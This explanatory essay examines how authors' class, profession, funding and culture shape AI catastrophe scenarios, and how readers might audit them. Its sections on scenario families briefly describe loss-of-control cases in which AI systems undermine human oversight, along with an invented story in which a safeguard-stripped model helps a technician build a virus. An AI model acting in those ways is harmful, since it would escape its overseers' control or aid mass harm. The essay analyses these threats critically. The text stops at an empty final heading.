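# How the social position and fears of their authors shape AI catastrophe scenarios, and how to audit them

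## What an AI catastrophe scenario is and what its author chooses

An AI catastrophe scenario is a connected account of how artificial intelligence could lead to a disaster, presented as possible but not necessarily likely. Company safety teams, government offices, think tanks, academics and bloggers all write them. Some are a paragraph long, while others, such as *AI 2027*, run to many pages. The author has to decide who causes the disaster, how it unfolds, who suffers and who might stop it. The author's social position, meaning class, profession, nationality, race, gender, employer and funding taken together, may influence these decisions. The same may be true of people who dismiss such warnings, since they also decide which dangers deserve a story.

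Here is an invented example.

> In March 2029 a laboratory technician in a Central Asian city, bitter at losing his job, downloads a free AI model whose safeguards someone has removed. Using its instructions, he spends four months making a more contagious influenza virus, then releases it in the airport. The first deaths are in London and New York, where hospitals fill within three weeks. Engineers at a Californian AI company use a newer model to design a vaccine and the US government ships it worldwide, but by the end of the year 40 million people have died.

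It contains at least seven choices.

| Choice | In the example | What the author could have written |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor (the person, group, state, company or AI system that causes the harm) | An unemployed technician acting alone | A state weapons laboratory, an AI company, the AI system itself |
| Motive | Resentment | Orders from above, profit, or none, if the release is an accident |
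| Failure path (the chain of events from the present to catastrophe) | Free model, home-made virus, airport, pandemic | A leak from a licensed laboratory that uses the same model |
| First victims | People in London and New York | Airport staff and their families |
| Rescuer | A Californian company and the US government | Local doctors, the World Health Organization, nobody |
| Date | March 2029 | 2045, or no date |
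| Left out | Whoever stripped the safeguards, and the firm that gave the model away | Either could have been the villain |

The row on first victims reflects an omission in the story. A virus released in an airport would infect cleaners and check-in staff early on, so some of the first deaths should be in the technician's own city. Those deaths are missing from the story, where the count starts in London. Omissions like this are hard to spot because nothing in the text points to them.

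Authors also choose how much harm counts as a "catastrophe". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of the scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word once a harm affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. Forty million deaths would easily meet the first standard, but whether they would meet the second depends on who counts as affected. "Existential risk" is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

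### Forecasts, threat models and fiction

The word "scenario" came from the theatre. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, adopted it for his hypothetical wars, reportedly because he liked its emphasis on making a story rather than a forecast. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) recount this history in *Defining scenario*, then try to settle what planners now mean by the term. They gathered 405 statements from the planning literature, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted words. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and internally plausible story about a future shaped by outside forces, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. The technician's story meets every part of this definition except the last, because it isn't part of a set.

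A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, so its accuracy can be judged later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical forecast from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A scenario gives no such probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats the likelihood of its five futures as outside its scope, and EFRAG's *Scenario* entry, in a glossary for European company reporting, states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

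People use the word "scenario" more loosely than the glossaries suggest. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenario-writing about AI and the news, allows for "predictive" scenarios about what will happen, as well as explorative ones about what can happen and normative ones about how to reach a target. A precise date also makes a story look like a forecast. But each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. For example, a bitter technician in one particular region is less likely than a bitter technician somewhere.

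A threat model is a working document for defenders. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat scenario* as a set of threat events tied to one or more specific sources. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes a malicious adversary. Chin avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. For those risks, a form with a box marked "adversary" encourages its user to look for one anyway.

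Risk modelling in the wider sense needs scenarios as raw material. Touzet and colleagues build on a scheme that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, in which a risk is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequences *x*. A full assessment is then a list of such triplets,

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

and if the scenarios do not overlap, the expected harm is the sum of the products pᵢxᵢ. The likelihoods and consequences attach to scenarios already on the list. A disaster that nobody has written down therefore adds nothing to the sum, however likely it is, and better estimates of the other likelihoods will not bring it back.

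Fiction is the genre closest to the AI catastrophe scenario. Spaniol and Rowland grant that scenarios are necessarily fiction, but a planner has to find them believable enough to work with, which rules out any that are too obvious or too strange. Unlike a novelist, who owes readers a good story, a scenario's author owes them a chain of causes they can check step by step. The two genres still overlap, and Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with exploring cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed.

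### Why people use scenarios at all

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, as insurers do with fires, because none has happened. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that statistical estimates rely on data that are scarce or unreliable for unprecedented risks, which leaves room for qualitative tools such as scenarios and expert interviews. Touzet and colleagues add that outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and that even the developers have no blueprint of a system that emerged from training on data.

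Governments that wait for data on AI risks may leave people exposed, while those that act early may entrench measures that do not work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Ranking dangers by likelihood does not resolve it, because that can exclude many of the novel dangers worth considering. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Defence planners have long prepared for attacks that are plausible and would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on their probability, and Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI.

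This seems right, but it removes a check on the author's assumptions. An analyst who blamed most fires on arson could look in the fire brigade's log and find faulty wiring instead, whereas an author who blames most AI disasters on lone malcontents has no such log. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, identifies this weakness in scenario analysis, which gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose and depends largely on what the participants happen to know. An author's social position could influence that choice, though it would take evidence to show whether it does.

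### The main families of AI catastrophe

In loss-of-control scenarios the threat actor is usually the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues define them as cases where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They name three conditions: the system can undermine oversight, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the chance. Some experts find human extinction by this route plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on systems that actively undermine control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers people who passively cede it.

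In a misuse scenario, such as the technician's story, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example by making a weapon or attacking a computer network. The AI system may work exactly as designed.

A seizure of power by people also involves human intent, but the danger comes from people who already hold power or are in a position to take it. AI gives them surveillance, persuasion and automated decisions on a scale that once required thousands of willing subordinates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes cases in which the technology behaves as its operators intend, and asks that any such scenario explain why the usual means of correction fail. Mengesha and colleagues sort their power-concentration scenarios partly by whether the actor has authority to use AI for the purpose, so the actor can be a lawful government.

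People could lose influence gradually, without a single day of disaster and without any person or AI turning against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers' wishes count for less. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios extend present trends but assume that attitudes will not change. This is a fair criticism of what the scenarios leave out, since people who saw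 this coming might change what they want and what they tolerate.

The last family is economic collapse, in which automation puts large numbers of people out of work and the political order breaks down as a result. Chin uses this as the standard example of a second-order effect, the kind that writers on AI risk tend to neglect. The collapse may not show up in the national accounts. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing while people can no longer afford land or energy. How close any of this is remains disputed. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones, but those figures include jobs in which AI would help the worker.

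These families overlap, and other authors divide them differently. Bengio and colleagues include a chapter on the labour market but none on concentration of power. Mengesha and colleagues make concentration of power one of their four severe classes but have no class for economic collapse. Chin surveyed many such schemes and calls the coverage and categories "fairly subjective".

### Three claims that need different evidence

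"The author's position shapes the scenario" can mean three things, and they come apart.

The claim that social position shapes catastrophe scenarios can mean that position affects who gets to write them. Evidence for this would come from comparing bylines, payrolls and grant records with a reasonable estimate of who else might have written. Finding that nearly every author had the same degree from the same few universities would be useful, but it would not show that other people would have written anything different.

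It can also mean that position affects what people write. Sociologists of expectations, who study how statements about a technology's future arise and what effects they have in the present, have theories of how this might happen. Testing it requires comparing authors who differ in position but answer the same brief with similar knowledge. Similar knowledge is hard to find. A virologist who writes about engineered viruses may fear them because of the job, or may simply know more about them than most people do.

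It can also mean that position affects which scenarios others take up in policy, research budgets or the press. Checking this requires the scenarios that were passed over as well as those that were taken up. The Government Office for Science is unusually open about how it chose. For its first set, in 2023, it combined five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. A critic who read only those five would be studying the voters' choices as much as the writers'. Uptake can also influence what gets written, as when Chin selected three of the six risks in that paper because leading AI companies already test for them.

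Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a narrow profession might produce a wide range of scenarios, and ministries might then pick only one kind. Or a very mixed group of authors might all write about the same villain because a funder asked them to.

A biased choice of scenarios also does not mean that any one of them is wrong. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once planned around 15 national scenarios, of which 12 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to show how a set of scenarios can skew preparations, which can happen even if each of the 12 describes a possible attack. If planners give every scenario equal weight and rank measures by the share of scenarios in which they help, a measure useful only against terrorists scores 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. One that helps in every other emergency but never against terrorists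 scores 20 per cent. Terrorism then gets four times the weight of all the other emergencies combined, even if no planner decided that it should. The list can therefore be criticised without disputing any scenario on it, and defending a single scenario does not justify the list.

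## How an author's position can shape a scenario, and when that counts against it

Claims about what a technology will do can have effects long before the technology works. The sociology of expectations studies these effects and, at least at first, sets aside whether the claims are accurate. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as a shift from looking *into* the future to looking *at* it. The field developed around stem cells, nanotechnology and similar areas. According to the Expectations Network, which formed in 2002 to bring the field's scholars together, the early hype in these areas often far exceeds the results.

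### Promises that harden into obligations

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. The evidence came from a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the international race to build high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations set the research agenda and protected the project.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, break this process into steps. People start with a vague picture of a possible world, then work out what specific functions the technology would need. They use this list to justify a protected space, usually a funded project. The cycle repeats, and the gap between promise and product may or may not narrow. Expectations also contain a script for how users, developers and others are supposed to behave in the future.

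Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. The point comes from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). This is an example of performativity, in which a statement about the future changes what happens. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes the same loop in AI, where expected productivity supports the spending that is meant to produce it.

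Most of this research is about hopes. Borup and Konrad thought that positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most fields, so applying the theory to warnings extends it. For example, the story of the technician who makes a virus with a free AI model could begin as a vague worry that AI might help someone do this. A ministry might then decide that companies should test their models for it. That would require a testing team, and the team would need a more detailed attacker to test against. After a few years, people would lose their jobs if the technician were dropped. The story also contains a script, since it gives the Californian company a vaccine to design and gives the airport staff nothing to do.

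### Who is most certain

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most confident in a technology are those at a middle distance from it, who use results they did not produce. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is made, the curve is high at both ends and dips in the middle. People who build and test the technology are less certain because they have seen how messy the tests were. Outsiders who oppose it, or who are committed to a rival, doubt it for moral, economic or political reasons.

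Brown and Michael applied this idea to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s one British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. The researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives whom Brown and Michael interviewed years later mostly looked back on such hopes as naive. Brown and Michael amended the trough in two ways as a result. A scientist who is raising money acts as a user of their own research and can sound as certain as any other user, then become doubtful again back in the laboratory. The trough also shrinks over time, as failures make more people cautious.

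Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found a more serious problem. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so it is hard to separate its producers from its users. The modellers were also sometimes worse than users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. So the trough describes how confident people feel, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

For AI scenarios, the certainty trough predicts that doubts about a finding will be lost as it passes from researchers to policymakers. A researcher who tested whether a model helps with virology will remember that half the volunteers misread the instructions, but a minister who reads a one-page summary won't know that. If the minister's office then writes a confident scenario, the confidence may reflect the office's distance from the laboratory more than the danger.

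### Shared pictures of a good future

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim work on a larger scale. Barkett quotes their definition of sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary contains a view of how people ought to live. It needs an institution behind it, so a chief executive's essay can convey one, but an anonymous blogger's can't. Once an imaginary is established, people stop seeing it as one option among several.

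A catastrophe scenario usually includes a picture of a desirable future, often in the rescue. The technician's story leaves the rescue to a private company and the US government, which promotes a way of running the world without an argument for it.

Barkett applies the idea to two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the other by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and declarative, while Amodei's is about ten times longer and full of qualifications. Barkett finds that both men deny being prophets but go on to make prophecies. Both treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as inevitable, and fit the risks into an optimistic story. They also make their companies central to the future without presenting them as businesses. Because competitors have reasons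 to sound different, Barkett attributes the resemblance at least partly to the position they share, while allowing that imitation and market pressure may have contributed.

The comparison is suggestive, but it has no control group, because both authors run AI companies. If a hospital director or a trade union leader made the same moves in a visionary essay, the genre would explain those moves better than running an AI company does.

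### Five ways for position to get into the text

Testing any of this on a particular scenario requires narrower claims about how an author's position affects the text. Five possible claims lead to different predictions.

Familiarity is the least sinister way an author's position can shape a scenario. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and a virologist can think of many examples involving viruses. If familiarity is at work, a scenario should be detailed where its author has worked and thin elsewhere. A virologist might write four paragraphs on growing the virus and half a sentence on the fall of the government. Authors from different professions should also describe different failure paths when given the same brief, and an author who changes fields should start to write about different dangers. The detailed part may well be the best part of the scenario,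 but it becomes a problem when the author or reader takes the detail as a sign that this path is more likely than the others.

Authors may also project their own conduct onto the threat actor. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that technology executives who fear a ruthless AI are doing this. If authors do project, their villains' motives and methods should resemble those of their own institutions more than those of others. For example, a general would imagine an AI that strikes first, and a fund manager would imagine one that corners a market. This is hard to test fairly, because a determined critic can find a resemblance between almost any villain and almost any author. One fair test would be to remove the authors' names and ask strangers to match villains to professions. Projection can also be accurate. If a former burglar assumes that other burglars will try the back window,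 his experience makes the assumption worth taking seriously.

Critics' most common explanation is material interest. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, whereas investors, patients and policymakers bear the consequences if the promise later fails. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that promises set in a distant, undefined future are almost impossible to check, so they can keep attracting money for longer than ordinary hype. If material interest shapes catastrophe scenarios, we would expect authors to tend to propose remedies they sell, and to describe different threats after they change employers.

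But the same interests can predict opposite claims. An AI company might gain from warnings, which make its product look powerful, or from reassurance, which keeps regulators away. A critic who explains the company's warnings by its interests, but would have explained reassurances the same way, has explained neither. The critic has to predict the company's position from its interests before reading what it wrote. Barkett raises a different difficulty, that the essays may help create the interests they seem to serve. For example, an executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future acquires an interest in remaining one.

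Selection by funders and audiences can bias a collection of scenarios even if every author is unbiased. Suppose 100 people write scenarios, 50 about lone attackers and 50 about governments. If a foundation publishes 40 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, 20 of the 25 published scenarios, or 80 per cent, are about lone attackers, although the authors were evenly split. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, venture capital has a similar power over which technologies get built, since it funds some imagined futures and not others. Selection would show up as a difference between the accepted and rejected drafts, so the evidence for it is mostly in the foundation's files.

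The last candidate is that authors omit whatever would be awkward for them. The technician's story leaves out the firm that gave away the model, which would be convenient if the author worked there. Barkett notes that the two essays omit futures in which other institutions lead or development goes more slowly, rather than arguing against them. If authors omit what is awkward, their own employer, funder or government should be missing from their scenarios more often than from outsiders' scenarios. Checking this requires a comparison set, meaning an independent list of actors or incidents to compare with the author's choices.

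Gaps can also have innocent causes. *Why do we need social singularity?* faults gradual AI scenarios for assuming that people's attitudes stay fixed, but that assumption need not be an attempt to hide anything. Engineers may leave out people's reactions because they were never trained to think about them, in which case the gap comes from what they are familiar with.

### When an origin is a reason for doubt

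Showing that one of these mechanisms shaped a scenario does not show that the scenario is wrong. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists accept this one because later experiments supported it.

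It is easy to commit this fallacy in the AI debate. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the complaints that two camps make about each other, but warn that both camps are partly caricatures. People concerned with present harms such as discrimination describe those who fear uncontrollable AI as a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, whose worries reflect how little they suffer from existing systems. The standard reply, which is correct but incomplete, is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Bristow and colleagues also cite cases in which people dismissed concerns about present harms as arguments about status.

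A complaint about the authors' wealth is better when it gives a hypothesis that anyone can check by reading the scenario, such as that rich authors have probably overlooked what happens to people who can't afford to leave the city. Concluding that a scenario is wrong because its authors are rich is a fallacy.

A scenario's origin also matters when the reader has to take the author's word for something. For example, the technician makes his virus in four months. The reader can examine any reasons the author gives for this figure, but if the author simply asserts it, the reader may reasonably ask how reliable the author is.

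Philosophers have a more ambitious way of using a belief's origins against it, called a debunking argument. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20°C. It will be right on some days, but someone who discovers that it is stuck loses their reason for thinking the room is at 20°C, though they haven't learned that it is at some other temperature. Similarly, a debunking argument has to show that a certain process produced a belief, that this process would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no independent support for it. If all three hold, the belief is unjustified, though it might still be true.

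The hard part with scenarios is showing that the process behind them does not depend on the truth. A future pandemic cannot cause anyone's present beliefs, so an author can respond only to present evidence about it, such as what current models can do. A critic therefore has to show that the author would have written the same thing if that evidence had been different. A grant programme that pays only for stories about engineered viruses would get them even if every laboratory test had shown that AI was no help. But an author who once abandoned a scenario after a test failed to support it has shown some sensitivity to evidence, whoever paid for the work.

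Standpoint theorists reply that a person's social position can also help them see what others miss. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and others developed this view from Marx's idea that workers can understand an economy in ways that its owners do not. A servant has to know her employer's habits, while the employer can get by without knowing hers. Most standpoint theorists think people have to work out such insight, usually together, by comparing their experience with the official account, and that it doesn't come automatically with being poor or female. In the technician's story, airport cleaners might know that the ventilation in one terminal has been broken since spring, which would change the failure path.

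A critic can fairly ask how to tell which social positions help people see clearly and which distort their view. Standpoint theory gives no general ranking, and it would be a bad theory if it let people win arguments by announcing who they are. Its claims are most useful when they point to something specific that others can check. In Lahsen's study of climate modellers, for example, some users of the models could see faults that the modellers had missed. In other cases, insiders will know better because they saw the tests.

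### How much it tells us that a group wrote it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight a scenario's origin should carry. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

new odds that the threat is real = old odds × P(written | threat real) / P(written | threat not real)

The two probabilities on the right, which matter only through their ratio, are the chance that this group would write the scenario if the threat were real and the chance that it would write it if the threat were not real.

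Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a free AI model could enable someone like the technician to make a pandemic virus. One scenario about this comes from an institute that depends on grants for pandemic work and would very probably have written it whether or not the risk was real. Another comes from a society of hospital microbiologists that rarely issues warnings.

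| | Institute | Microbiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing if the threat is real | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of writing if it is not | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ratio if the group writes | 1.125 | 6 |
| Reader's probability afterwards | 22% | 60% |
| Ratio if the group stays silent | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Reader's probability afterwards | 11% | 10% |

The institute is more likely than the microbiologists to write about a real threat, but its scenario is much weaker evidence because it would probably have written one even if the threat were unreal. Despite the institute's bias, the scenario's existence slightly raises the reader's probability that the threat is real, from 20 to 22 per cent. It would lower that probability only if the institute were more likely to write when the threat was unreal, as a company might be if it invented dangers to distract people from real ones.

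If even the institute says nothing about a threat, however, the reader should halve the odds they give it, which is almost as large a change as the microbiologists' silence would justify.

Ten scenarios from the institute also provide less evidence than ten independent scenarios, whose ratios would multiply to about 3.2. If the same grant paid for all of the institute's scenarios, the last nine add very little.

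None of this affects the arguments inside the scenario. Suppose the institute describes a trial in which untrained volunteers used the model to complete the hardest laboratory steps, and this result is five times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. The reader's odds go from 0.28 to 1.4, or a probability of 58 per cent, so a scenario from a very predictable source can still be persuasive. If the volunteers turn out to be biology graduates, the trial may not be evidence of the threat at all, and the reader goes back to 22 per cent. With the microbiologists, the reader risks counting the same evidence twice, because they may have broken their usual silence only after seeing this trial.

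In practice, nobody can measure how often a group would warn about an unreal threat in exactly these circumstances. A rough substitute is its record of how many dangers it has warned about and how many of those materialized.

### The same treatment for warnings and reassurances

The same reasoning applies to people who say there is nothing to worry about. If a company would lose money under regulation, its reassurance is weak evidence of safety. A warning from that company might be strong evidence of danger, provided it had nothing to gain from the warning.

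The sociologist David Bloor made this a general rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Historians had tended to explain scientists' false beliefs by politics or religion, and their true beliefs by the fact that they were true. Bloor's symmetry principle requires the same kinds of explanation for both. If funding helps explain why some people fear AI, the funding of people who don't fear it needs examining too. The principle does not imply that all beliefs are equally justified. Someone who has explained why one person expects a catastrophe and another does not must still look at their arguments.

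Brown and Michael's interviews include an example of what happens without it. A kidney surgeon blamed the inflated hopes for animal organs partly on a prominent scientist and a drug company, and said that putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology. The same surgeon saw no reason to expect obstacles on that scale for stem cells, which were then at the height of their promise. A biotechnology researcher attributed the hype in both fields to the pressure on people who need money. Brown and Michael apply their analysis to this researcher too, noting that such scepticism makes it harder for a new field to win support.

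## Readings that find class, race and religion in fears of AI

Critics have long read fictional monsters as stand-ins for real people, such as foreigners or the poor. Several writers have read the superintelligent machine in the same way, as standing for a company, a slave revolt or the Last Judgment. Most of their evidence is resemblance, so the strength of their arguments depends heavily on what they conclude from it.

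### The machine as a company

In 2017 Elon Musk gave a magazine the example of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. It keeps improving itself until it covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields, and humanity dies out as a side effect. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, asks why technologists find this believable when most people find it absurd. His answer comes down to four steps:

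1. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take almost any form. A machine that spends all its time proving theorems would be as reasonable a guess as one that destroys the world.
2. Silicon Valley nevertheless imagines a machine that pursues one goal, grows exponentially, wipes out its rivals and lets nobody stop it.
3. Silicon Valley's own companies behave like this, or would like to.
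4. The technologists have therefore projected their companies onto the machine, and their fear reflects them rather than a real threat.

Chiang considers a simpler explanation, that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data. He rejects it because, if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. This is a fair way to test a claim about interests, and from it Chiang concludes that the fears are probably genuine.

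In the best-known reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects that people can find a resemblance between any two things. For example, someone could claim that physicists imagined black holes, which suck in everything around them, because superstar physicists like Einstein were drawing university money away from the humanities, yet black holes exist. Alexander also argues that companies resemble the feared AI systems because both push towards a target and ignore whatever it leaves out, as evolution does with offspring and politics does with votes, so the resemblance need not be a projection. If he is right, the bad behaviour of companies is some evidence for the fear.

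Alexander adds that the fear did not start in Silicon Valley. The original theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on AI, and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. This counts against step 4 as an account of where the scenario came from. A weaker version of the step could still be true, in which executives chose this existing scenario over others because it felt familiar.

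The post does not answer step 1, which matters most to whether the danger is real. Some of Alexander's commenters did, arguing that a machine with almost any goal can use more resources, so even the theorem-prover might take ours to prove better theorems. If they are right, destructive machines make up far more of the possibilities than Chiang assumes. Their argument is one of the main supports for the fear, and the psychology of executives doesn't help to decide whether it is correct.

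Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, keep the comparison with capitalism but apply it to everyone. They agree that some warnings are sales talk, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. But sales talk doesn't explain why such stories frighten people who have nothing to sell. Their own explanation also has four steps:

1. A company that stops seeking profit loses out to its competitors, and a chief executive who refuses to seek it loses the job. The machines that companies own therefore serve a drive that no particular person chose.
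2. People tend to imagine a mind behind anything that talks, and somebody in charge behind anything that happens.
3. The only technology people have met that seems to have a will of its own is the kind in step 1. When a chatbot talks to them, they imagine that it has the same will.
4. People experience the drive for profit differently depending on their class, so the same nightmare means different things to them.

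An owner can experience the drive as their own ambition. An AI researcher who might be fired for talking about risks experiences it as a threat to their independence, even though they are paid for their expertise. Many workers feel that the drive already runs their lives. Blix and Glimmer point to the strikes by American screenwriters and actors in 2023 and by dockworkers in 2024. The strikes were about replacement, consent and pay, not extinction.

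Step 3 is the weakest. The engineers who built the Soviet nuclear arsenal had no shareholders, but they also served a drive that none of them had chosen. People could just as well imagine a machine that follows the logic of an arms race. Step 4 is the most useful, because anyone could test it by giving the strawberry story to shareholders, programmers and dockworkers and asking what frightened them. If all three groups gave the same answers, that would count against the class reading.

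### The machine as a rebel

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which manufactured workers rise up and exterminate humanity. The word derives from the Czech for forced labour. Louis Chude-Sokei, in an essay for Glass Bead, argues that the plot grew out of nineteenth-century fears of slave reprisals and colonial resistance, and a later terror of workers' uprisings. If he is right, people who fear a machine revolt have partly inherited a fear of slaves, colonised people and workers.

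Some of the evidence is quite direct. In 1931 an American engineer showed off "Rastus Robot", billed as "the mechanical negro", in a re-enactment of the William Tell legend. In 2007 the AI expert David Levy compared the future arrival of robots to "hordes of people from a hitherto-unknown and far-off land". Chude-Sokei also draws on Afrofuturism, a body of Black writing and art about the future, to suggest that for the descendants of enslaved people the apocalypse has already happened. He finds Black responses to predictions of another apocalypse are often close to blasé, which a survey could check.

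The slave-revolt reading fits Musk's strawberry picker poorly, because the machine has no grievance. Blix and Glimmer trace stories like Musk's to Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which enchanted brooms flood a house because the apprentice doesn't know how to stop them, not because they are rebelling. Scenarios in which an AI does harm by following its instructions seem closer to Goethe's poem than to Čapek's robot revolt, so a critic has to argue for the slave-revolt reading one scenario at a time. Even where that reading fits, dismissing the danger because of where the story came from would be the genetic fallacy.

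### White machines

*The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) argues that robots are nearly always portrayed as White, although one might expect fiction to show them as Black if they stand in for slaves. Its evidence comes from humanoid robots, the voices of chatbots and virtual assistants, stock images, and films and television. It also cites experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who recoloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of Black and White people. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants assigned the robot the matching race, and only 7 to 20 per cent said that race did not apply.

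Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why intelligent machines are imagined as White. White designers may be modelling machines on themselves. People in Western cultures may associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people, and so expect an intelligent machine to be White. And White machines may let people fantasize about a comfortable life without any people of colour, even as servants.

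Cave and Dihal think the first explanation, that White authors draw themselves, is insufficient. If it were enough, the aliens those authors create would be White too, but the same film industry has often given aliens the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype. Cave and Dihal hand-picked their examples of aliens, but their argument still includes a comparison, which most readings of this kind lack.

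Their second explanation also covers machines that rebel. They argue that White audiences cannot imagine being overtaken by people they regard as inferior, so even films modelled on slave revolts, such as *Blade Runner*, have White androids. They suggest that such images could distort people's view of the risks, for instance by drawing attention to White professionals' jobs when AI is likely to hurt marginalised groups more. The images alone can't establish that they have this effect.

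Quillette's *The White of the AI* argues that the dataset is tiny. The critic counts 39 images, 35 of them from two Google searches, and finds fewer than ten separate robots among the second search's 18 results. The critic also thinks that a white plastic robot suggests race no more than a white bathtub does, and that Cave and Dihal left out counterexamples such as the Black androids in the television series *Westworld*.

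The complaint about numbers is right, because two searches on one day in April 2020 cannot show how common White machines are. The bathtub objection is also stronger than it looks. Bartneck's experiments used skin tones rather than white plastic, and he and his colleagues wrote only that white plastic robots are "presumably White". The complaint about *Westworld* is mistaken, since Cave and Dihal name the series as a recent exception.

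Park (2021), a more sympathetic critic, argues in *More than Skin Deep* that they overlooked gender. Of the 18 robots in the second search, 14 have square jaws and broad shoulders and look deep in thought. The assistants that companies sell tend to have soft, patient, female voices. In films, male machines are often warriors, while female ones rarely have power over humanity's fate, and those that do are almost always seductresses. Park also thinks that hiring more diverse actors would not be enough, because when a Black actor voiced Darth Vader, the Black voice still belonged to a villain.

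Cave and Dihal (2021) reply in *Race and AI* that portrayals of AI are varied but not diverse, because White machines can be geniuses, killers or lovable children, whereas machines of other races appear only as stereotypes. In *Ex Machina*, the White android Ava talks her way to freedom, while the Japanese-looking Kyoko is a silent servant and the Black android Jasmine has no head.

The exchange also shows that one character can support opposite readings, which makes it weak evidence for either. Park reads Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator as a "dark" savage who threatens White humanity. Cave and Dihal read his muscles as a sign of Whiteness, on the grounds that a bodybuilder's physique shows the mind's control over the body. The claim that White machines play a wider range of roles is easier to test. Someone could choose a hundred films by a fixed rule and compare the roles that machines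 of each apparent race play. The result might still not apply to written scenarios, which often give the AI no face or voice.

### The machine as a god

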